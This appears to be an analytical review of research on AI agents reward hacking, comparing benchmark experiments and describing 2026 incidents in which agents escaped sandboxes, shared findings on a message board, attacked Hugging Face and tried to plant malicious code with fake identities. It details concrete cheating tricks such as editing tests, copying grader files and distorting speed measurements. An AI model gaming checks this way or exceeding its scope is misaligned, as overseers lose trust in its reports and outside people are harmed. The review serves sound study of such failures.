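The choice of runs matters even more. Zheng and colleagues did not sample runs at random, and they included hacks that researchers had deliberately elicited as well as natural ones. They found hacking in 48 of the 55 runs they took from the SkillsBench benchmark, or 87%. Those 55 came from a pool of 23,648 runs, and 48 is 0.2% of that pool. Neither percentage is the true rate of hacking, because nobody reviewed the remaining runs in the same way.

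Even within one benchmark, an overall rate can hide most of the variation between models. CAISI's figures for SWE-bench Verified cover five models with 498 tasks each, or 2,490 runs. Two runs, 0.1% of the total, succeeded by looking up newer code, and both were by o3. Five succeeded by disabling checks or writing code to suit the tests, all by o4-mini.

Detection methods also vary in which hacks they catch. METR tried two methods on the same set of runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores uncovered three hacks, and an AI monitor uncovered four. Only two hacks were found by both methods, so there were at least five, and each method missed some. AISI likewise treats its own monitor's results as a lower bound.

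Evaluators who rely on a model's written reasoning would catch a much larger share of hacks in some tests than in others. AISI found that models often did not discuss their cheating in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half of the time. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

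Conclusions about how capability relates to cheating don't carry over well from one study to another either. AISI found no clear trend, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic found that more capable models generally cheated more. According to CAISI, the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic experiment used deliberately impossible tasks.

### Different models on the same tests

Comparing models on one set of tests avoids many of these problems. Gray Swan ran 20 models on 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that these covered 11 environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

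The models faced the same scenarios, so each had the same chance of an opening being present. The gap must come from how often the models found openings or how often they used the ones they found. The main difference is probably how often they used them. A newer model should usually be at least as good at finding openings as an older one from the same company, yet Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and its Opus 5 in 14.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash.

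The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% doesn't look like noise. A model could also score well by recognising that it is in a test, or by cheating in ways that the graders miss. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for its public tests itself, although it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

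Human testers also had a reason to cheat on METR's tasks, because METR paid them more for better scores. METR knows of only one who hacked a task in the way that models did, but it cautions that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so.

In CAISI's tests on CVE-Bench, several models bypassed the intended flaw in the same few tasks, presumably because those tasks had the easiest loopholes. The loopholes seem to have largely determined where models could cheat, though differences between models affected how often they did.

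## What changes when the opening, the model, the task or the instructions are varied?

Surveys of past runs can't fully separate the effect of a loophole from the effect of the model, because both vary between benchmarks. Experiments can, by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. They show that closing loopholes greatly reduces hacking, but that replacing the model or rewording the instructions can reduce it by a similar amount even with every loophole still open.

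### Changing the opening

Kunvar Thaman, an independent researcher, designed the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* so that agents could do them honestly or find shortcuts. The four task families, each with six steps, are preparing data and training a small model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. An agent may get a single step or a chain of steps in which later ones use earlier results. The sandbox has no internet connection, and the instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring.

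A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct answer, and a separate set of rules searches the agent's log for exploits, so a run can give the right answer and still count as a hack. Thaman checked 100 of these verdicts by hand and disagreed with three, in which the agent had listed a folder's files but not used what it found.

In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for requests that meet certain conditions and write down their ID numbers. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder and noticed a subfolder that the instructions never mentioned. The subfolder held a grader's file with the correct IDs, and o3 copied them. This took two commands, while the honest method takes about eight. When Thaman removed the subfolder, which the task didn't need, o3 did the search honestly. This is what we would expect if reward hacking depends on exploits that designers leave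 exposed.

Thaman says that the ordinary sandbox contains no planted weaknesses and follows common practice in public benchmarks, which often keep test files where the agent can read them. Thaman made four changes to harden the sandbox and tried them both together and one at a time.

| Change to the sandbox | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names, or codes that later files must repeat | 5.2% |
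| Checks that the agent really carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| A protected grader with strict rules about format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Agents succeeded in 83.2% of runs before hardening and 82.8% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching from one known exploit to another would not explain the fall in the exploit rate, because the rate counts every kind of hack that the rules can detect. This is the best experimental evidence that observed reward hacking depends on exploits designers left exposed.

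An agent in a hardened sandbox would need a new kind of exploit, which the rules could still miss. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits. The hardening comparison starts at 6.5%, but the 13 models' rates on the standard tasks average only 4.6%, so the comparison probably also includes harder tasks or longer chains.

Another experiment, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), tested two kinds of access to the same file separately. It altered the tests of ordinary coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass. The tasks were 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, such as that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other. Agents had instructions to follow the written description rather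 than the tests, so an agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug-fixing tasks.

The agents could normally both read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from rewriting them. Reading the tests therefore helped agents work honestly, but they didn't need to be able to edit them.

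Making the tests read-only did not stop the other ways of cheating that Zhong and colleagues found. An agent could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it, counted the calls to a function and gave a different answer the second time, or returned an object programmed to be equal to anything compared with it. These tricks require only the ability to write code, which designers can't take away from a coding agent.

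Locking the test file reduced cheating more in some models than in others. On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, the Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used all four cheating methods, each in more than 14% of cases, so the lock reduced their cheating less.

### Changing the model

Thaman tested 13 models on the same tasks in the same sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one in 13.9% of runs. Differences between companies' models could have many causes, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and the same initial training on large amounts of text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning.

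V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 2.6%. The interval for R1-Zero was 10.0% to 18.5%. The gap between the two models was similar in all four families of tasks. It was widest in the tasks about speeding up programs, where V3 used an exploit in 0.7% of runs and R1-Zero in 15.8%.

R1-Zero and V3 had the same openings, so R1-Zero must have been better at finding them or more willing to use them. It succeeded in 81.2% of runs and V3 in 77.8%, so a large difference in skill is unlikely, though task success doesn't directly measure skill at finding exploits.

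The comparison is also limited because DeepSeek's later training of the two models differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Thaman therefore treats the result as strong evidence of an association rather than proof of a cause. The samples were also small, at 40 task instances and 35 chains per model, because a single run could cost $5 to $50.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested the same question on four pairs of models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by using reinforcement learning to train the first to reason. The tests covered eight settings, most of which involve no programming. In one, a sales agent without enough valid sales can reach its quota by logging an invalid one. In another, a customer-service agent can leave out the link to a feedback form when the customer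 is angry. A third asks for a summary of an article whose file is empty, and the grader checks only the summary's format.

Some of these openings are actions the agent needs to do its job. A sales agent has to be able to log sales, and a customer-service agent has to be able to send a link to invite feedback, so designers could add checks on these actions but could not remove them.

Training to reason raised the average rate of gaming in all four model pairs, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, where the earlier model had already learned from reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. This may be because developers use many coding tasks when training models to reason.

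Some of the increase in hacking reflects greater ability, since a few of the earlier models struggled to make enough progress in the more complicated settings to hack at all. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading companies' training environments, so they couldn't tell whether training had rewarded actual hacks or encouraged a style of reasoning that led to them.

They then varied how much each model reasoned before acting. All six models gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three. The pattern also varied by setting. With more reasoning, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest overall gaming rates with reasoning switched off. Extra reasoning can evidently lead a model either to find an exploit or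 to reject one.

### Changing the task

Thaman also kept the openings fixed and made the tasks harder to complete honestly. The harder versions had two to ten times as much data, less time and memory, more misleading files and stricter hidden checks. Successful honest runs typically took 23 commands, up from 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
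| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two models that started at zero are too small to be statistically significant by themselves. The evidence is that the rate rose for all 13 models, which would happen only about once in 8,000 experiments if each rate were equally likely to rise or fall.

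*Reward Hacking Benchmark* attributes the increase to the honest route to a score getting longer while the shortcut does not, which makes the shortcut more attractive even to a model whose training normally suppresses such behaviour. But the harder versions changed several things at once, and an agent that issues twice as many commands also has more chances to find an opening. Some of the increase could come from agents finding more openings, not from their being more willing to use them.

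Longer chains of steps had a similar effect. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four and jumped at five. The fifth step in each family is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right. Thaman thinks this explains the jump. However, the jump is based on few cases. Each of the 13 models ran five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five of 65 chains. Length alone would also produce some increase, since an agent with a constant 1.5% chance of hacking at each step would hack in 7.3% of five-step chains.

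ImpossibleBench found the opposite pattern. Agents were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a bug-fixing task if the original task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating agent needs time to understand the software, and more time when the bug is harder. The two results are compatible because Thaman's harder tasks lengthened the honest route without changing the shortcut. In an impossible task, the honest route scores nothing at any difficulty, and a harder original task makes cheating harder too.

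GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off programming puzzles, compared with 76% of the one-off bug fixes. The tools differed as well as the tasks, since agents working on the puzzles normally had none and could only submit code. Most models cheated more on the puzzles when they had a fuller set of tools. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average pass rate on solvable bug-fixing tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

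As in Palisade's chess study, the agents could succeed only by cheating, so these rates don't show how often they would cheat on tasks with an honest solution. Some passes may also reflect confusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting it was supposed to replace, and said this was for backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

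### Changing the instructions

Zhong and colleagues gave agents the same conflicting puzzles with four different prompts. The loosest told the agent to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original puzzles.

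Both models cheated more than 85% of the time even with the next-loosest prompt, which did not ask agents to pass the tests. The loosest prompt's instruction to pass every test may still explain some of the cheating, because it conflicts with the description when a test is wrong. Wording had less effect on bug fixing, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with a strict one.

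Giving agents permission to stop had a larger effect. When the researchers let them end an impossible bug-fixing task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that in their three settings with unsolvable tasks, permission to give up also greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on the others or slightly increased it. It worked best in the missing-article setting, where the rate fell to 7% for xAI's Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

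Here the designers reduced hacking by giving the agents an honest way out, which is the reverse of hardening because it adds an option. A sceptic could fairly call the earlier lack of that option another design mistake. But correcting it leaves the original opening in place, so the improvement has to come from what the agents choose to do.

Explicit prohibitions also reduce reward hacking, even when the exploit remains available. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit each setting was meant to measure. This lowered the average rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting, where the designers could not have removed the ability to log a sale, but fell only slightly in the coding settings. The researchers point out that people deploying a model would seldom know all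 the exploits to forbid.

Telling agents not to hack can also fail when they cannot succeed honestly. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes tests of a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and instructions. Agents given an impossible version often hacked it even when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

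Telling a model about a loophole, unlike forbidding its use, can increase hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models were trained with a prompt explaining that they could rewrite the checking function, and they did so nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the explanation for testing, the hacking almost stopped, although the function was still just as easy to rewrite.

The largest comparison of prompts is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode. The study tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty hacking puzzles from Cybench. Each model tried each puzzle once under each of three prompts, for 1,518 runs in total. The agents had a command line and web search tools.

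One prompt did not mention cheating. The standard warning told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the sandbox's files. The severe warning listed the forbidden actions, said the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and human reviewers checked the runs for cheating, including failed attempts.

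| | No warning | Standard warning | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes involving cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Passes without cheating | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Runs that searched the web for answers | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Runs that probed the sandbox for answers | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The figures for the standard warning cover 21 models, because one stopped almost immediately in most of its runs.

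The agents without a warning had search tools and were not told to avoid looking up solutions. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from making the rule clear, as in Hoang's chess test. The 8.5% that remained is harder to attribute to an unclear rule, because in seven runs under the severe warning the model referred to the prohibition and then broke it.

The rise in clean passes, from 132 to 174, suggests that models had been cheating on some puzzles they could have solved honestly. The rise probably overstates how often this happened, because Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the agent searched for a solution, whether or not the search helped. Some of the extra clean passes may come from models that solved the puzzle themselves both times but searched when they hadn't been told not to.

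Models responded very differently to the warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of the 23 puzzles without a warning, on two with the standard warning and on none with the severe one. Qwen3 Coder Next tried on four puzzles under every prompt. Each model had only one try at each puzzle under each prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone could make two runs of the same model differ by about four puzzles. Chance therefore can't explain the change in Opus 4.8, but it could explain many of the smaller changes.

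Both a model's instructions and its beliefs about how its work will be checked can affect whether it cheats. According to *Why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro cheats depends partly on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success.

### When cheating moves to another opening

Dreadnode's results include some evidence that warnings redirected cheating from web searches to probing the sandbox. Without a warning, web searches for answers outnumbered attempts to probe the sandbox by more than ten to one. Under the severe warning, there were 25 searches and 20 attempts to probe the sandbox, and seven models that had never probed it without a warning did so.

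The shift between methods was small compared with the overall fall in cheating. Between the mildest and most severe prompts, 136 fewer runs searched the web and only five more probed the sandbox, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The proportions also changed because the models that had searched most stopped altogether. So some models may have switched methods, but most of the cheating that disappeared was not replaced by another kind.

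Removing an opening gives a more direct test than forbidding its use. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) developed an automated way to do this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. They first told three leading models to hack 1,968 command-line tasks. The models found hacks for 323 of them (16%), and many of these tasks could be hacked in several independent ways.

In one such task, the agent has to set up a virtual screen that supports three resolutions. Agents built empty software packages with the right names, started a dummy process that looked like the display program, or replaced the command that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. A grader that checked whether the command was genuine would still accept the other two tricks.

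The researchers then ran three AI agents in a loop. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. This repeats until the hacker finds nothing new or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the grader's code, so it is better at finding weaknesses than an agent that sees only the task.

They tested this on KernelBench, whose tasks ask for fast programs for graphics processors and share one grader. The grader calculates speedup by dividing a reference program's running time by the submitted program's. After the fixers had blocked other tricks, one hacker slowed the reference program down by making it do useless calculations before each measurement, and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. An agent without the grader's code didn't find this trick in any of 49 attempts.

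The hackers in the loop were still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, but the repairs stopped outside attackers. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the original grader in 76% of its attempts but never succeeded from the eighth round onwards. The final grader also blocked every attempt to use a collection of exploits published by other researchers, 62% of which had worked before. Displacement can therefore end, at least for a particular attacker and a fairly uniform set of tasks.

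However, the repairs could also block honest solutions. The KernelBench run checked each repair against a single reference solution, which did not use the standard method for submitting custom code. The fixers blocked that method along with the exploits, and the final grader rejected every honest solution in the test. After the researchers relaxed two of the defences, the grader accepted between 92% and 98% of the honest solutions and still blocked the attacks.

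Results were weaker on 77 more varied tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking success rate fell from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. Changing the grader could not repair one task, which asks an agent to erase data securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the grader can't detect whether the agent overwrote the data.

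Zhong, Segal and colleagues instructed their agents to hack, so their experiment measures which openings remain and how easily an agent can find them. It gives little evidence about how often an agent with ordinary instructions would look for another opening after losing the first. Thaman's agents had ordinary instructions, and their total exploit rate fell by almost 90% after hardening.

A model may keep finding new exploits for longer if it continues training while designers repair the old ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates a society that closes loopholes one at a time in its rules on subjects such as drug patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds of training in five environments, models kept finding loopholes unless a repair changed the reward function. Many repairs addressed the visible wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so the model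 learned to satisfy the new wording while still using the same mechanism. Later exploits were also subtler.

### Necessary for the hack, but not sufficient

o3 could not have copied the list of IDs if the file had not been there. Every particular hack needs its opening in this sense, which is the trivial reading of the sceptic's claim. The hardening experiments support something stronger, because agents that lost a shortcut often did the work honestly. In those cases, the designers could have prevented the hacking by removing things that the task didn't need.

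An exposed opening does not always lead to a hack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in the same sandbox as o3 and used no exploits on the standard tasks. Even R1-Zero used no exploit in 86% of its runs. In the sales setting, a single instruction brought use of the opening close to zero, even though it was still available.

The experiments can't settle whether the opening or the model matters more. In Thaman's tests, hardening cut the exploit rate by a factor of about 8, and replacing R1-Zero with V3 cut it by a factor of about 23. The second factor is larger only because Thaman compared two very different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and V3 both had a rate of 0.6%, so replacing one with the other would have made no difference.

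The factors also affect one another. If a model never hacks easy tasks, hardening the environment can't reduce its hacking on them, and its developers might credit its training for a result that partly depended on the tasks being easy. Similarly, read-only files would seem a much better defence to someone who tested them only on Claude Opus 4.1 than to someone who tested them on GPT-5, which had more ways to cheat without touching the tests.

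## What do the 2026 incidents show about openings nobody knew of?

Two incidents in July 2026 show that agents can get past the precautions of designers who know a lot about reward hacking. In a security test at OpenAI, agents found flaws in supporting software that the company had not known about, and they found another after it repaired the first. In a test at Britain's AISI, the evaluators had given agents open internet access, so the agents didn't need a flaw to reach the outside world. Both incidents fit the claim that a hack needs an opening, but the OpenAI incident makes it harder to say that designers left the opening exposed.

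### What OpenAI supplied and what the agents found

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at attacking software. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, and the agent must exploit it to obtain a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that the sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability.

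The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI supplied an internal server that provided software packages. OpenAI also gave many of the sandboxes the same credential for this server. The server and the credential worked as built. But the agents all used the same server, and in May some of them discovered that they could leave notes there for each other. OpenAI says they did this without exploiting any vulnerability.

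The agents also discovered flaws in the service that let them reach the internet and later gave them administrator privileges. In early July their activity overloaded the service. OpenAI investigated, removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable functions it had identified, and started a fresh copy of the service on 6 July. Evaluations resumed the next day. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw, and by that evening they had a new message board.

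The best outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the site that hosts many benchmarks. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into parts of the company's production infrastructure, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online.

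| What the agents used | Supplied or discovered | What happened after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Package service | Supplied | OpenAI removed it from these sandboxes after the attack |
| Shared credential | Supplied | OpenAI withdrew it in early July; agents managed without it |
| Space for messages on the service | Supplied unintentionally | OpenAI wiped the old board; agents started a new one |
| Earlier flaws in the service | Discovered | OpenAI blocked them; agents found another |
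| Exposed Hugging Face credentials | Discovered | Hugging Face revoked them, and the agents lost access |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's systems | Discovered | Outside OpenAI's control |

The early-July repair was an unplanned test of whether closing an opening would stop the hacking, and the hacking moved elsewhere. The test wasn't clean because, as OpenAI notes, the research model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier message board and internet route existed. A model without that experience might not have looked for a replacement so quickly, or at all.

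The last two rows of the table involve mistakes by people who had nothing to do with the test. An agent that can reach the internet can exploit such mistakes. The test's designers can't fix them, so they can only try to keep the agent from reaching the internet.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right flag for any task. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting these flags, without attacking anyone.

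The agents held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to search their records for evidence of cheating. No such check existed, but hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, describe the motive differently. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its count, around 60% were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked and roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. But if the classifications are broadly right, keeping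 the answers off Hugging Face would have removed only part of the reason for attacking it.

Many benchmarks have weaknesses like the predictable flags and the missing check, and OpenAI could have fixed both. A better grader alone probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, since the agents already believed they faced one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, most agents that lost their shortcuts did the work honestly, but many of the agents on the message board had no honest way to succeed.

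### Unsolved tasks and rewarded probing

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, in any of OpenAI's internal evaluations. These made up 22% of the tasks in ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of those 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified vulnerability. If that is right, models solved at least 70 or so tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and must have obtained those flags in some other way. But the estimate could be too high.

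Time probably explains part of the effect. An agent stops once it solves its task but otherwise continues until its budget runs out. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed to reason for longer. The research model was also unusually persistent by design, and OpenAI says its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task.

Training had rewarded the same habit of looking for ways around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its interface had no such function. The agent explored its surroundings, gained control of the machine and changed the time, and the grader rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into where the library was stored, copied the library and received the reward for a correct answer.

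OpenAI reviewed the reasoning recorded in one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that such out-of-bounds probing increased over the part of the run it examined. The company says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

This is good evidence for the mechanism that *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes, in which exploitable training environments teach a habit that later appears elsewhere. It isn't proof, because OpenAI did not train a second copy of the model without the faulty tasks. It does suggest how the sceptic could explain the July attack. The agents may have looked for unknown flaws because known kinds of mistake in the training tasks had taught them that looking is rewarded. If so, designers could have prevented the attack by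 repairing those tasks months earlier, even without finding the flaws in the package service.

### The same tasks under production conditions

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. OpenAI compared the simple, generic instructions used for testing research models with the system prompt and harness used in its products. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work.

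The propensity to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some of these tests. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the propensity "can" fall this much, so the figure may be closer to a best case than an average. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the Codex harness, which is for coding, in another. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

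Even so, a change in the openings can't easily explain a fall this large. The tasks still came from ExploitGym, but the model approached them differently. The prompt experiments in ImpossibleBench and at Dreadnode support the same conclusion.

A low rate may not be enough when thousands of agents run at once and share what they find. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure under the simple instructions (both figures are invented). A hundredfold reduction would cut the number of such agents from 1,000 to 10. In July, a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, where the other agents could use them.

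Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% joined the attack. Their instructions had told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and many of those that joined noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One agent justified continuing on the grounds that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to join at all, and they found none that tried to alert a human.

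OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 1,200 on the board were a small, unrepresentative minority, and most had got there by looking for a way to cheat. The 90% figure describes how agents behaved once they had gone far outside their task.

The independent investigation gives better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which they believe together cover most of the relevant activity. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company defined the dates, agreed the questions with them and could redact non-public information. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and which made errors in the analysis.

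They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they did not check OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for the figures on rewarded probing and on the production harness.

### An open connection at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a much simpler opening. In 122 runs, seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No agent left its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

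In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are less informative than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

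As at OpenAI, some tasks seemed impossible. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. AISI thinks this probably encouraged the behaviour. But the behaviour did not require a seemingly impossible task, because agents in other runs acted the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

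AISI and OpenAI give different accounts of what the agents had been told not to do. AISI says it did not specifically tell them to avoid using the open internet in this way or manipulating people. According to Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, OpenAI said in a blog post that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. Both accounts may be true if the prompt limited internet use in general terms without naming specific forbidden actions.

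AISI describes the evidence on how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people as mixed. In the most serious case, the agent seems to have attacked the wrong target. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report, according to which the agent apparently mistakenly believed that the software project was connected to its challenge. If so, the attack could not have earned it any credit even if it had worked. The route to a better score was imaginary, like the check at OpenAI, but the attempt affected real people.

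The sceptic can explain this case fairly easily. Willison, a software developer, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and missing filters. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could presumably have let agents download tools without letting them contact strangers. The agents did not need most of the network access they had, and AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

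An incident at Irregular, a company that tests models, involved an even plainer mistake. OpenAI reports that Irregular told its models they had no internet access but had accidentally left the test connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model mistook that website for part of the exercise and attacked it. The incident involved no unknown flaw, and it was hardly reward hacking, since the model seems to have been attempting its assigned task.

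### Were the unknown flaws left exposed?

Only the OpenAI incident seriously challenges the sceptic's claim, because it is the only one in which agents relied on flaws that their designers could not have listed. On one reading, the claim still holds, because an unknown flaw is still a defect, and the maker of the package service can repair it once somebody reports it. OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June its monitoring detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym and to agents using the package service as a message board, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

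The sceptic can add that designers can make a flaw harmless without knowing about it. If a sandbox has no connection to a package service, flaws in that service don't matter. OpenAI eventually removed the service from these sandboxes. Software installed in advance could replace it for many tasks.

On the other reading, "left exposed" means little once agents can find openings that designers can't. ExploitGym tests how well models exploit software flaws, and it runs on software that also has flaws, so the better a model is at the test, the more openings it can exploit in its own sandbox. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

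A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the supporting software has n unknown flaws, and an agent has an independent chance q of finding each one. Its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 20 flaws, an agent that has a 1% chance of finding each one will find at least one 18% of the time. If the designers remove half of the flaws, this falls to 10%. The same repairs help much less against a stronger agent with a 10% chance per flaw, reducing the figure only from 88% to 65%. Agents that share their discoveries do better still, because only one of them needs to find a flaw.

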